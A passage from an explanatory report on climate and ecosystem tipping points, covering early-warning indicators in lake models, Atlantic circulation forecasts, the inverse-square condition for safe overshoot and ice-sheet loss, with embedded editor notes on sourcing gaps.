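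Du Plessis and colleagues also describe a single score called informedness, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.

A method can score well even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 out of 100 lakes are about to tip, and a method has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. It catches 8 of the 10 and raises false alarms for 18 of the 90 safe lakes. Its informedness is 0.6, but only 8 of its 26 alarms, or 31%, are correct. Researchers who tested it only on lakes that had tipped would miss all 18 false alarms.

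Whether to act on such a warning depends on the costs and on the time available. The expected gain from acting is:

gain = p × w × D − C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is correct, w is the probability that the action works in time, D is the damage it would prevent and C is its cost. With the 31% from the example, damage of 10 and a cost of 1, the expected gain is 2.1 if the action always works in time. If it works in time only one time in five, the expected result is a loss of 0.4. The method is equally accurate in both cases, but the warning is useful only when people can act effectively in the lead time.

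Du Plessis and colleagues note that if an action costs nothing, it is worth taking without any warning. Expensive actions need an accurate warning and enough time. A warning can also come too early, when acting would cost more than it has to or might prove unnecessary.

### Fast and slow ways to save a lake

The time needed to act can matter more than the accuracy of the warning. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) studied this in *Turning back from the brink*, using a model of a lake fishery that can settle into two states, one dominated by large predatory fish and the other by the smaller fish they eat. The small fish also eat the predators' young, so once predators become scarce, more of their young die and the predators become scarcer still.

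Anglers can tip this lake by catching too many predators, and people who build along the shore can tip it by clearing the fallen trees where young predators hide. The authorities can restrict angling quickly, but the habitat recovers only gradually.

According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch in the model lake would prevent permanent change even ten years into a shift caused by angling. For a shift caused by shoreline development, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started. The deadlines for the two actions are therefore at least 55 years apart, measured from the start of each shift.

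Warning signs in the model increased sharply only once a shift had begun. That was early enough to avert the shift by restricting angling, but decades too late to do so by restoring the shore. Biggs told Environmental Research Web that existing indicators may be useful only where people can quickly change what drives the shift. Waiting for visible damage is no better, and Biggs and colleagues advise against managing such lakes by trial and error.

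Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, found a similar contrast in a model of phosphorus pollution, using values from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Phosphorus moves between the soil, the water and the sediment on the lake bed. The sediment releases little phosphorus while the water contains little, but the release increases steeply at about 2.4 grams per square metre of lake. This adds phosphorus to the water, which causes further release.

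They gradually increased the phosphorus entering the lake until it tipped, which happened between years 225 and 275 of the simulation. In one version the phosphorus came directly from industry, and in the other from farmland. The total entering the water reached the same level in both, and in year 300 they cut off the source. The lake polluted by industry recovered fairly quickly. The lake polluted by farmland took much longer because the soil had stored phosphorus and kept releasing it.

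Leaving out random variation, the model describes the soil with one equation:

dU/dt = F − cU

U is the phosphorus in the soil, F is the amount added each year and c is the fraction of U that washes into the lake each year. Farmers control F and can reduce it to zero. After that, the flow into the lake, cU, falls only as fast as the stored phosphorus runs out. If c is 2% a year, the flow takes about 35 years to halve.

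Contamin and Ellison found that even with rapid and intensive management, an indicator had to give at least 20 years' warning to bring the chance of tipping below 5%. The warning time needed grew exponentially as managers took longer to intervene. In the fishery model, by contrast, action on angling could wait until after the shift had begun. The models represent different processes, and a ban on fishing does not have to overcome the inertia that stored phosphorus gives a lake.

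Both results come from models in which the researchers know where the threshold is. The indicators perform less well in real lakes, according to *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Contamin and Ellison anticipated part of this problem, finding that the best of their six indicators relied on rapid fluctuations in the record and that all six quickly lost power as random variation increased.

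People around a lake can also shorten the reaction time without waiting for their local government. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) describes a simulation, based on field data, in which slow decisions and slow implementation strongly affected how long a lake took to recover. In the simulation, individuals who acted early and put social pressure on others could make up for delays in municipal policy.

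### Shifts that nobody notices

When a system changes slowly, people may not notice that it has passed a tipping point. Hughes, Linares and colleagues (2013) argue in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* that many ecosystems change gradually after passing a tipping point, especially over large areas. People can easily miss, ignore or deny such a change because each year looks much like the last.

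In the timeline by Du Plessis and colleagues, the same slowness lengthens τ_rev, the period after the crossing in which people can still reverse the change. But it also lengthens detection, so the extra time is useful only if detection doesn't use it up. Suppose that people could save a forest for up to 40 years after it crosses its threshold, and that their response takes 15 years. They have five years to spare if they recognise the crossing after 20 years, but they are five years too late if they recognise it after 30, even though the forest may still look healthy.

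### Forecasting a date for the Atlantic circulation

Some researchers have tried to use slowing recovery to estimate when a system will reach its threshold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that the Atlantic overturning circulation would reach its threshold in about 2057 if emissions continued as usual, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128.

Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used northern North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the average global warming to isolate the part that depends on the circulation.

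They then calculated variance and autocorrelation over 50-year windows. Both rose above their normal range in the window centred on about 1970 and stayed there. To get a date, they assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold and that the pressure on it had been increasing linearly. They fitted a model based on these assumptions to the record and calculated when the pressure would reach the threshold. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 simulated records to get the interval.

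The interval leaves 11 to 105 years from 2023, with a central estimate of 34. With a reaction time of 30 years, the ratio τ / T is 2.7 at the early end, 0.9 at the central estimate and 0.3 at the late end. The forecast therefore cannot show whether people still have control, even if all its assumptions are correct.

The same model shows that the method may give little lead time. In a simulated approach lasting 110 years, a 50-year window could reliably show increased variance only from about 47 years before the threshold. By about 16 years before it, the warning was no longer useful, because a random disturbance would tip the circulation early after an average wait shorter than the window. Each window is centred on the year it describes, so the data for a reading 47 years before the threshold would be complete only 22 years before it, too late for a response that takes 30 years. The actual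 record left its normal range earlier than this calculation would suggest, in a window that ended in 1995.

The published interval includes only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that an interval of this kind cannot capture an error in the model itself. They describe several ways in which extending a trend to a date can fail:

- The pressure may speed up, slow down or reverse. Cuts in emissions could slow it, and faster melting in Greenland could speed it up.
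- A different part of the system may become the least stable, which abruptly changes the trend in recovery speed.
- The system may be too far from the threshold for the simple model to apply, or may go through a smaller tipping event first.

The choice of data also affects the forecast. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global warming because that best matched recent direct measurements, whereas an earlier study subtracted it once. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend repeating such an analysis with every defensible version of the data to see how much the forecast changes.

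A more basic objection is that there may be no tipping date to find. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether present knowledge is enough to anticipate large, irreversible changes in the climate system. It notes that such forecasts assume a fold, but the collapses seen in climate simulations may be temporary responses rather than switches between two stable states. If so, 2057 has no clear meaning as a tipping date.

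Recent studies also disagree about how close the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is to its tipping threshold. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) interprets the warning signals as evidence that the threshold is getting closer. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign that the circulation has weakened. Both could be right, because a system can become less stable before its average state changes much. But near a fold the average should eventually decline too, so the lack of any weakening would be evidence against a threshold only a few decades away.

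A probability over a fixed period avoids some of these problems, and later events can test it. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a simple model of the Atlantic that gave a 15% chance of a partial collapse within 100 years. For the timing test, the most useful period is the reaction time. If a response takes 30 years, people need to know the chance that the circulation will pass the point of no return within that time. They can act on that number without knowing the exact date.

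### Where the 30 years come from

Lenton and colleagues put the reaction time for the climate at "30 years at best". That is roughly the time between 2019, when they wrote, and 2050, which Spratt in Resilience calls the conventional date for reaching zero emissions. The figure therefore depends on a target as well as on how fast the work can go. From 2026, 2050 is 24 years away, but the passing of time has not made the work any faster. If it still takes 30 years, it will finish in 2056.

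Aengenheyster and colleagues started from a 14% share of energy from sources without carbon emissions. Raising that share to 100% in 30 years requires adding 2.9 percentage points a year, and doing it in 20 years requires 4.3. Spratt considered the possibility that only 10 to 15 years remain, which would require 5.7 to 8.6 points a year.

Spratt attributed the 30 years to physical and economic limits. Only the physical limits set a minimum for τ, because countries need time to build factories, train workers and replace long-lived infrastructure, however much they spend. But they could close a coal plant before it wears out if they accepted the loss, so a reaction time that is longer because countries want to avoid such losses is partly a political choice.

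His examples of compressed timetables, the Manhattan Project and the moon landings, only partly support this argument. They show that a government can decide quickly and spend heavily on an urgent goal. But each project had one main customer and produced a small number of machines, whereas decarbonisation means replacing equipment that belongs to billions of people. The examples are better evidence that countries could shorten the decision delay than that they could shorten the work itself as much.

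A shorter decision delay would still help a great deal. Under the carbon budget formula, starting a linear decline one year earlier saves as much carbon dioxide as finishing it two years faster. Political will, finance and the readiness of institutions affect when the decline can start. Du Plessis and colleagues cite research that recommends monitoring these factors alongside the climate, because the time left for useful action depends on both.

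The 30 years end when net emissions reach zero, so they don't include any wait for the temperature to respond. How much this matters depends on the goal. Staying below a temperature limit only requires warming to stop. The carbon budget method assumes that warming stops roughly when net emissions reach zero, since otherwise a fixed budget could not correspond to a fixed limit. On that assumption, the wait adds little to τ.

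Bringing the temperature back down takes much longer because of the inertia that Stover described. If a system has already crossed its threshold and will recover only in a cooler climate, the reaction time extends beyond the 30 years needed to reach net zero to include the decades of cooling that follow, unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air or cool the planet by other means.

<!-- For the editor: two items in the brief rest on thin sources. The researcher did not reach the critique of tipping dates by Ben-Yami and colleagues, so the criticism comes from Du Plessis and colleagues and from "Predicting tipping points". No source turned up on how soon temperature responds after emissions stop, so that passage reasons from the carbon budget method and from Stover. The two newest Atlantic studies, van der Bolt and colleagues and the paper on real lake data are reported from their titles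 only. The fishery model's figures of 10 and 45 years come from a news report, because the full paper would not open. -->

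## Crossing a threshold briefly without tipping

After a system crosses its threshold, people may still have time to reverse the change. Du Plessis and colleagues denote this period τ_rev. Its length depends on how far and for how long the pressure exceeds the threshold, and on how slowly the system changes.

### Why a slow system tips late

A system that can tip is like a ball in a valley filled with thick syrup, where the ball rolls slowly and stops when the ground is level. The bottom of the valley is a stable state. The hilltop beside it is an unstable state, because a ball balanced there could roll either way. Beyond the hill, a second, deeper valley represents another stable state, such as a collapsed ocean current.

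As the pressure increases, the first valley becomes shallower, and its bottom and the hilltop move towards each other. At the threshold they meet and the valley disappears. Nothing holds the ball back now, but the ground is almost flat, so the ball starts rolling very slowly.

If the pressure falls below the threshold again, the hill reappears behind the ball, which keeps rolling away. As the pressure falls further, the hilltop moves outwards. If the hilltop passes the ball, the ball rolls back into the first valley. After an overshoot, the pressure must therefore stay below the threshold for some time for the system to recover.

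*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the delay between crossing a threshold and tipping with two imaginary parts of the climate, one fast and one slow, that both have a threshold of 2 °C. Warming rises steadily and passes 2 °C after 50 years. The fast part tips almost immediately. The slow part starts to tip only after warming has passed 2.5 °C, and finishes at about year 100.

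### The inverse-square condition

Ritchie and colleagues give a condition for a safe overshoot, assuming that the pressure rises and falls symmetrically:

χ < 16 s² / t²

- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance from the threshold down to the final level.
- s is the system timescale, or recovery time, at the final level.
- t is the time that the pressure spends above the threshold.

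Suppose s is 50 years, the threshold is 2 °C and warming eventually returns to 1.5 °C. The distance from the threshold to the final level is 0.5 °C, so χ = 1 means an overshoot of 0.5 °C.

| Time above 2 °C | Largest safe χ | Largest safe overshoot | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 4 | 2 °C | 4 °C |
| 200 years | 1 | 0.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 400 years | 0.25 | 0.125 °C | about 2.1 °C |

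Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the permitted overshoot to a quarter, which is why this is called an inverse-square law.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived the law from the way systems behave close to a fold. Let x be the state of the system, measured from its value at the threshold, and let q be the amount by which the pressure exceeds the threshold. Near the fold:

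dx/dt = a q + b x²

Here a and b are positive constants. While q is positive, both terms push x upwards, and the system eventually runs away unless q falls again. If q follows a parabola with a peak of R and stays above zero for a time t, then q = R(1 − 4z²/t²), where z is the time since the peak. The law follows in three steps:

1. On the borderline between recovering and tipping, the system moves at a constant speed, x = aRz. Substituting this into the equation shows that it is a solution only if abRt² = 4.
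2. When the pressure stays at a distance Δ below the threshold, the system recovers at a rate of 1/s = 2√(abΔ), so ab = 1/(4s²Δ).
3. Putting this value of ab into abRt² = 4 gives R/Δ = 16s²/t², and R/Δ is χ.

The second step also shows that someone could misuse the condition by changing the final level without changing s. A final level of 1 °C instead of 1.5 °C doubles the distance to the threshold, but the system also recovers faster, so s falls from 50 years to about 35. These changes cancel, so the permitted overshoot for a given time above 2 °C stays the same, whereas leaving s at 50 years would wrongly double it. A lower final level can still help, because warming that is heading for 1 °C may fall below 2 °C sooner.

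The law holds only for small, slow overshoots. For 50 years above the threshold, it would allow an overshoot of 8 °C, which is far outside the range where the equation describes a real system.

The law works well within that range. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested it on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which moist winds release heat over land, and the heat strengthens the winds. Haze and changes in land cover can weaken the winds by reflecting more sunlight. The monsoon shuts down if the share of sunlight reflected stays above about 0.53, compared with 0.47 today. In the model, the share could exceed the threshold by 0.005 for about 30 years without a shutdown, or by 0.02 for about 15 years. Quadrupling the overshoot halved the permitted time, as the law predicts.

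For the timing test, the condition lengthens both the time left to intervene, T, and the reaction time, τ. Suppose that warming crosses the 2 °C threshold in 2050 and peaks at 2.5 °C, and that s is still 50 years. Warming can then stay above 2 °C for 200 years without tipping the system, so the deadline is 2250. Counted from 2026, T is 224 years instead of 24. But τ now also includes the cooling after net zero, and returning below 2 °C could take a century or more.

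### Slow currents and fast forests

Ritchie and colleagues applied the idea to a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, with an assumed threshold of 4 °C. In one run, warming exceeded the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The circulation fell from 9 sverdrups (9 million cubic metres of water per second) to 2 and stayed there. In another run, warming exceeded the threshold by 2 °C but settled in 1,150 years. The circulation weakened sharply, then recovered.

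The larger overshoot was safer because an overshoot's duration matters more than its height. Under the inverse-square condition, doubling the height shortens the permitted time by only about 30%, whereas the second run reached 1.5 °C in a third of the time.

Fast elements tip after much less time above their thresholds. In the 2021 models, warming could exceed the thresholds of the ice cap and the Atlantic circulation for centuries without tipping them, but those of the Amazon rainforest and the Indian monsoon for only decades or even years. The same warming path can therefore tip one element but not another. When warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5 °C, the ice cap melted but the forest survived, because warming never reached the forest's threshold. When warming peaked at 5 °C and settled in 120 years, the ice cap survived but the forest died.

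Ritchie and colleagues conclude that fast elements determine how high warming can safely peak, while slow elements, which tend to have lower thresholds, determine the level at which it must settle. A government that planned only for a slow element, such as the Atlantic circulation, could accept a peak that would destroy a faster one, such as the Amazon.

### How many elements would tip

The 2021 study covered four elements. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) extended the method to many more, using thresholds and timescales that Armstrong McKay and colleagues had estimated in 2022. Each estimate had a low, a central and a high value, which the paper treated as the 5%, 50% and 95% points of a probability distribution. It then calculated how many elements would probably tip at each level of peak warming, both if warming stays at its peak and if it exceeds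 1.5 °C for only 100 years.

| Peak warming | Elements likely to tip if warming stays there | Elements likely to tip if warming is above 1.5 °C for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1 to 4 | no overshoot |
| 2 °C | 4 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 °C | 8 to 11 | 4 |

A century-long overshoot to 2 °C tips about as many elements as settling at 1.5 °C without overshoot. Most of the extra tipping at 2 °C comes from staying there. Counting elements gives each one equal weight, though, and losing the coral reefs would have very different effects from losing an ice sheet.

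The slowest elements tipped only after warming had exceeded 1.5 °C for nearly 1,000 years, and Greenland's ice tipped only after more than 10,000 years. Coral reefs and the subpolar gyre, a rotating current in the North Atlantic, were the most vulnerable. If warming stayed above 1.5 °C for less than 30 years and peaked below 2.5 °C, every element in the study might avoid tipping.

That last result uses only the central estimates. If a fast element such as the coral reefs has a lower threshold or a shorter timescale than its central estimate, it could still tip within the 30 years.

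Even if warming settles at 1.5 °C without an overshoot, one to four elements may eventually tip, because their thresholds may be lower than that. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the long-term risk of irreversible change may remain substantial unless warming falls below 1 °C.

### If the threshold is lower, or there isn't one

An error in the threshold changes both the time that the inverse-square condition permits above it and the time actually spent there. In the example with s = 50 years, warming that peaks at 2.5 °C and spends 200 years above 2 °C is on the borderline. If the threshold is really 1.8 °C, the overshoot is 0.7 °C instead of 0.5 °C and the distance to the final level is 0.3 °C, so χ is 2.3 and the permitted time falls to 131 years. The same path spends about 237 years above the lower threshold, nearly twice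 the permitted time.

Real uncertainties are much larger. The 2021 study assumed a threshold of 4 °C for the Atlantic circulation, but published estimates range from 1.4 to 8 °C, as van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) point out in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*.

They also question whether the circulation has a fixed warming threshold. In a full climate model, they increased carbon dioxide at three rates. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still stable at 5.5 °C of warming. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present rate of about 2.6, it began to collapse at about 2 °C, as it did at 5 parts per million a year.

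The speed of warming matters in this model because the ocean needs time to adjust. Under slow warming, the surface and the deep water become lighter together, while stronger evaporation makes the Atlantic saltier and helps its surface water sink. Under fast warming, the surface becomes lighter before the deep water can follow, and the sinking stops. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping because the sinking could have continued if the same warming had come slowly.

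If van Westen and colleagues are right, the usual form of the inverse-square condition does not apply to the circulation, because there is no fixed level from which to measure the overshoot. A short overshoot could be dangerous if it is short because temperatures rise very quickly.

Their result depends on a large adjustment. Climate models tend to make the circulation too stable, so the researchers added fresh water to the model Atlantic to bring it closer to collapse. When they added less, the circulation recovered under a moderate emissions scenario in which it otherwise collapsed.

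*Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no tipping in a different full model, which also simulated Greenland's melting ice. Its simulations warmed the planet by 0.2 °C a decade, held emissions at zero for at least 50 years and then cooled the planet again. The circulation weakened from about 17 sverdrups to 6 at 7 °C of warming, but it strengthened promptly in every cooling run. Doubling or tripling the emission rate made almost no difference to the circulation's strength at a given temperature, which is the opposite of what van Westen and colleagues found.

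Different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Van Westen and colleagues started with a circulation of about 13 sverdrups, weakened by the added water, while Guo and colleagues started with one of 17. If the real circulation is closer to collapse than most models suggest, the more reassuring result may not apply to it.

Most of the other evidence from full models points to recovery. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2025) reports that the circulation recovered fully in seven of eight models after carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year and then fell at the same rate. Those runs left out meltwater from Greenland, so the study added it to its own model until 2250 and then stopped it, while keeping carbon dioxide high. Over the next 200 years, the weakening due to meltwater shrank from 2.7 sverdrups to 0.7.

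Recovery can still come too late for the people living through the overshoot. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* describes simulations in which the circulation has not recovered by the end of the century. If the planet cools while the circulation is still weak, high northern latitudes can become much colder for about 100 years.

More detailed models may not settle the matter soon. The Oxford physicist Tim Palmer said that even comprehensive models are unreliable guides to tipping, because they cannot accurately represent the small-scale processes that drive it. His comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of climate tipping points*, a collection of comments on the 2021 study.

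### Random shocks and linked elements

The inverse-square condition sharply separates safe overshoots from unsafe ones. Random disturbances blur that boundary, because a run of bad years can push a system over the hilltop even if the pressure never reaches the threshold. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber calculated the probability of tipping with random disturbances. The condition is a good guide when disturbances are very small compared with the speed of the overshoot. When the overshoot is slow enough for disturbances to dominate, tipping becomes almost certain, because the system stays near the threshold long enough for one of them to tip it.

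Disturbances can also tip a system when the pressure on it is changing much more slowly than it would have to change to tip the system alone, as *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) shows. A cautious planner should therefore leave some margin within the permitted overshoot.

Tipping can also cascade between linked elements. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the inverse-square law for this case and tests it on two pairs of simple models.

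In the first pair, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation reduces rainfall over the Amazon. The circulation briefly falls below its final collapsed strength, so the forest may cross its threshold only temporarily. Sinet and colleagues varied the strength of the link from 0 to 0.88. Below 0.55, the forest never crossed its threshold. In their example runs, it crossed and recovered at 0.57, but tipped at 0.62. They conclude that safe overshoots may not be a robust feature of this pair, because these occur only in a narrow range of link strengths.

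In the second pair, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation. At the estimated strength of this link, the circulation crossed its threshold briefly without tipping only if the ice sheet collapsed over about 1,810 to 2,355 years. A faster collapse tipped the circulation, and a slower one never pushed it over the threshold. Present estimates put the real ice sheet and circulation well inside the range where the threshold is never crossed.

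In both pairs, another system's collapse determines how long the overshoot lasts. People may be able to cool the planet quickly, but they cannot speed up the collapse of the Atlantic circulation to protect the Amazon. T for the second element may therefore run out when the first can no longer be saved.

Some links between climate systems reduce the risk of tipping. The review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* notes that a weaker Atlantic circulation carries less heat north, which helps to stabilise Greenland's ice. It also warns that estimates of the strength of many links rest on expert judgement. Steven Lade of the Stockholm Resilience Centre told the environmental news site Mongabay that any estimate that ignores interactions is likely to be optimistic. His claim seems right for the Amazon but may not hold for Greenland.

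### Whether people can cool the planet in time

An overshoot is safe only if warming comes back down. Apart from reflecting sunlight, the main way to lower the temperature within a century or so is to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit. In the Science Media Centre collection, the Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen calculated that going from a peak of 4 °C back to 1.5 °C within 100 years, which the 2021 study had treated as safe, would require removing more than 6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is over 60 billion tonnes a year, 50% faster than people now emit it. Guo and colleagues' model planet cooled at about the same pace, so the prompt recovery in their simulations would require removal on a similar scale.

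Even a much smaller overshoot could require removing a lot of carbon dioxide. Schleussner and colleagues studied a path on which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero in 2060 and warming most likely peaks near 1.5 °C. They simulated it with 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with different plausible settings. In a quarter of the versions, returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 required net removal of at least 400 billion tonnes, or 10 billion tonnes a year. Methods other than planting forests now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, so they would have to grow about 5,000-fold to do this alone.

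Some of the removal might be needed just to stop further warming. Warming may continue after net emissions reach zero, and Schleussner and colleagues estimate that offsetting it could take up to 200 billion tonnes of removal by 2100. In that case, the reaction time for merely holding a temperature limit also extends beyond net zero.

These figures allow a rough timing test for the 2025 results. Suppose that long-term warming passes 1.5 °C in 2030 and peaks at 1.8 °C in 2056, 30 years from now, when the world reaches net zero. The 30-year limit expires in 2060, so T is 34 years. At Allen's pace of 0.25 °C a decade, removing 0.3 °C takes 12 years. The reaction time is therefore 30 + 12 = 42 years, and the ratio of reaction time to T is 1.2. Control over the fastest elements has then already been lost, even with removal on a scale that may never be possible.

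The 100-year limit is more realistic, though whether it can be met depends largely on the height of the peak. It expires in 2130, which leaves 74 years for cooling after net zero. Schleussner and colleagues give a cooling rate of 0.03 to 0.04 °C a decade if all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide, reach net zero. Over 74 years, that would lower the temperature by 0.2 to 0.3 °C, about enough for a peak of 1.8 °C. A peak of 2 °C would need 0.5 °C of cooling, which on Allen's figures means removing about 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

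Schleussner and colleagues warn that reflecting sunlight to lower peak warming could commit people to both reflection and carbon removal for several centuries, because nobody knows how strongly the climate will respond or how quickly emissions will fall.

The inverse-square condition applies only to tipping, and an overshoot that avoids tipping still causes lasting harm. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century above 1.5 °C adds about 40 centimetres to sea-level rise by 2300, and cooling the planet afterwards does not undo deaths from heatwaves.

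### Whether the finding invites delay

Lade told Mongabay that people could easily misread the 2021 study as permission to do nothing about the climate for a century or more. Writing in the Science Media Centre collection, Karsten Haustein of the Climate Service Center Germany also feared that the study might encourage delay by suggesting that all will be well if warming later returns to 1.5 °C. He doubted that carbon removal would ever reach the necessary scale.

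Lade also objected that the models are too simple to show whether a delayed response is reversible. For instance, some Antarctic ice may already have begun an unstoppable retreat whose effects will not appear for centuries. Peter Cox, who worked on the 2021 and 2025 studies, replied that the models are deliberately simple and that he expects the result to apply to more complex ones, although researchers still need to confirm this.

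Cox draws a different lesson from the same result. He thinks the world will probably cross some thresholds temporarily, and calls this "not a reason for despair, but instead a reason for stronger action". Crossing a threshold does not make tipping certain, so cutting emissions afterwards can still save the slow elements.

The condition for a safe overshoot gives little support to delay. For a given system and final level, whether an overshoot is safe depends on its height multiplied by the square of the time spent above the threshold. Delay usually increases both. If each grows by 20%, the product rises by 73%, enough to push an overshoot from 60% of the safe limit to above it.

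<!-- For the editor: the page for Guo and colleagues gives a publication date of 14 October 2026, a week after this report's date. Please check that it is out before publishing. The timing tests for the 30-year and 100-year limits are my own arithmetic from Allen's and Schleussner's figures. -->

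## Ice sheets that may be past stopping but can be slowed

An ice sheet changes so slowly that people can lose the power to save it centuries before most of its ice has melted. They may still control how fast it melts during those centuries. A test of whether there is still time to save the ice sheet leaves out this speed, which determines how long people on the coast have to build defences or move away.

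### How an ice sheet keeps shrinking

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level. Near the coast, the ice thins enough to float, and the line where it leaves the rock is called the grounding line. The floating ice beyond this line forms shelves that hold back the glaciers. When warm seawater melts the shelves from below, the glaciers speed up and the grounding line retreats inland.

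In many places the rock slopes down towards the interior, so a retreating grounding line moves into thicker ice, which flows out to sea faster. Suppose a glacier gains 100 units of snow a year and loses 100 units of ice across its grounding line. Warm water then pushes the line back to where the ice is thicker, and the glacier starts losing 115 units a year, while the smaller area behind the line collects only 98. The glacier is now shrinking by 17 units a year, and the line may keep retreating even if the water stops warming. If the rock sloped upwards inland, the line would move into thinner ice, the outflow would fall and the retreat could stop.

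Glaciologists call this process marine ice sheet instability, and it can spread from one part of an ice sheet to another. Lenton and colleagues cite a model in which the collapse of the ice around the Amundsen Sea destabilises the rest of West Antarctica. They also mention that tall ice cliffs may be unstable, which could speed up the loss, but researchers have too few observations to say by how much.

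In Greenland, the main feedback is that melting lowers the ice surface into warmer air, which causes more melting. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) uses two models, and in one of them the air is 6 °C warmer for each kilometre lower. At that rate, an ice surface that sinks by 500 metres becomes 3 °C warmer, even if the climate stays the same. Melting also makes the surface less reflective, so it absorbs more sunlight.

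Other processes counteract the loss. The rock under an ice sheet slowly rises as the weight on it decreases, which lifts the remaining ice into colder air. In one of Bochow and colleagues' simulations, Greenland lost 40% of its ice and then, because of this uplift, grew back to about 75% of its present volume. Heavier snowfall in the cold interior can also replace some of the ice that melts near the edges.

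### Ten metres, quickly or slowly

In 2019, Lenton and colleagues wrote that future generations might already face an unavoidable sea-level rise of about 10 metres. They gave figures for three bodies of ice:

- West Antarctica could add about 3 metres.
- The Wilkes Basin in East Antarctica could add 3 to 4 metres.
- Greenland could add 7 metres.

These add up to 13 or 14 metres, so "about 10 metres" is a rough figure, and the evidence for each part differs. The grounding line in the Amundsen Sea was already retreating. The Wilkes Basin might have been undergoing the same instability, but in later simulations by Sutter, Jones and colleagues (*Climate intervention on a high-emissions pathway*), its grounding line stayed in place until the year 3000 in every emissions scenario. Their model starts with too much ice on that coast, so it may underestimate the loss. Greenland had probably not reached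 its threshold in 2019, since Lenton and colleagues put the danger at 1.5 °C of warming. If West Antarctica was the only one of the three past saving, the unavoidable rise was closer to 3 metres than to 10.

The speed of the rise still depends on warming. Lenton and colleagues expected 10 metres of sea-level rise to take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C, which averages 1 millimetre a year. Their upper estimate for warming above 2 °C was 1,000 years, which averages 10 millimetres a year. Over an 80-year lifetime, the sea would rise by 8 centimetres at the slower rate and 80 centimetres at the faster one. The timing test gives the same result for both, because the time left to save the ice, T, is near zero and the reaction time, τ, is at least 30 years.

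The 1,000-year figure comes from a study of Greenland alone and may be too short for the ice as a whole. Sutter and colleagues found that even under very high emissions, Antarctica would raise sea level by only 2.9 to 4.0 metres by the year 3000. In Bochow and colleagues' two models, Greenland's ice took up to 5,000 years to disappear under the most extreme warming they tried, about 6.4 °C worldwide. The difference between the slow and fast cases may therefore be less than tenfold. In both sets of simulations, more warming still speeds up the loss of ice.

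People can also apply the timing test to the speed of the ice loss, by replacing "loss of the ice" with "warming above 2 °C" as the outcome to avoid. Vinke and colleagues' carbon budget for 2 °C is 25 years' worth of emissions, and about 18 years' worth will remain at the end of 2026 if emissions stay level. Cutting emissions to zero in a straight line over 30 years would use 15 years' worth, so the cuts could begin as late as the end of 2029. On these figures, there could still be time to avoid the fastest melting even if it is too late to save the ice.

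### Two deadlines for Greenland

Will Steffen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, estimated in 2019 that 20 to 25 years might remain before the world was committed to losing Greenland's ice. With a reaction time of 30 years, the ratio of reaction time to time left (τ/T) is 1.2 to 1.5, so control is lost. In Ritchie and colleagues' 2025 study, Greenland could spend 10,000 years above 1.5 °C. Using that figure for T gives a ratio of 0.003, which suggests there is almost unlimited time to act.

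The two figures measure different periods. Steffen counted the years until the climate becomes warm enough to melt the ice sheet if the warmth lasts. Ritchie and colleagues measured how long the climate can stay that warm before cooling can no longer bring the ice back. Both could be right, because Greenland could cross its threshold in the 2040s and still be recoverable thousands of years later.

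Which one to use as T depends on what people are able and willing to do. If they can only cut emissions, temperatures will stay high for a very long time after the threshold, so the crossing is effectively the deadline. If they can also cool the planet, the deadline is much later, but τ then includes the time the cooling takes.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1.7 °C and warming peaks at 2 °C in 30 years. Schleussner and colleagues give a natural cooling rate of 0.03 to 0.04 °C a decade for a world with no net emissions of any greenhouse gas. At that rate, returning to the threshold takes another 75 to 100 years, so the reaction time is 105 to 130 years, about 1% of the 10,000 years available. If emissions never fall that far and nobody removes carbon dioxide, this cooling won't happen, however much time is available.

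The 10,000-year figure is also less certain than it looks. Ritchie and colleagues did not model interactions between tipping elements, and they note that some of the thresholds they used may come from simulations that had not reached a steady state. But they point out that their result for Greenland agrees well with Bochow and colleagues' much more detailed models.
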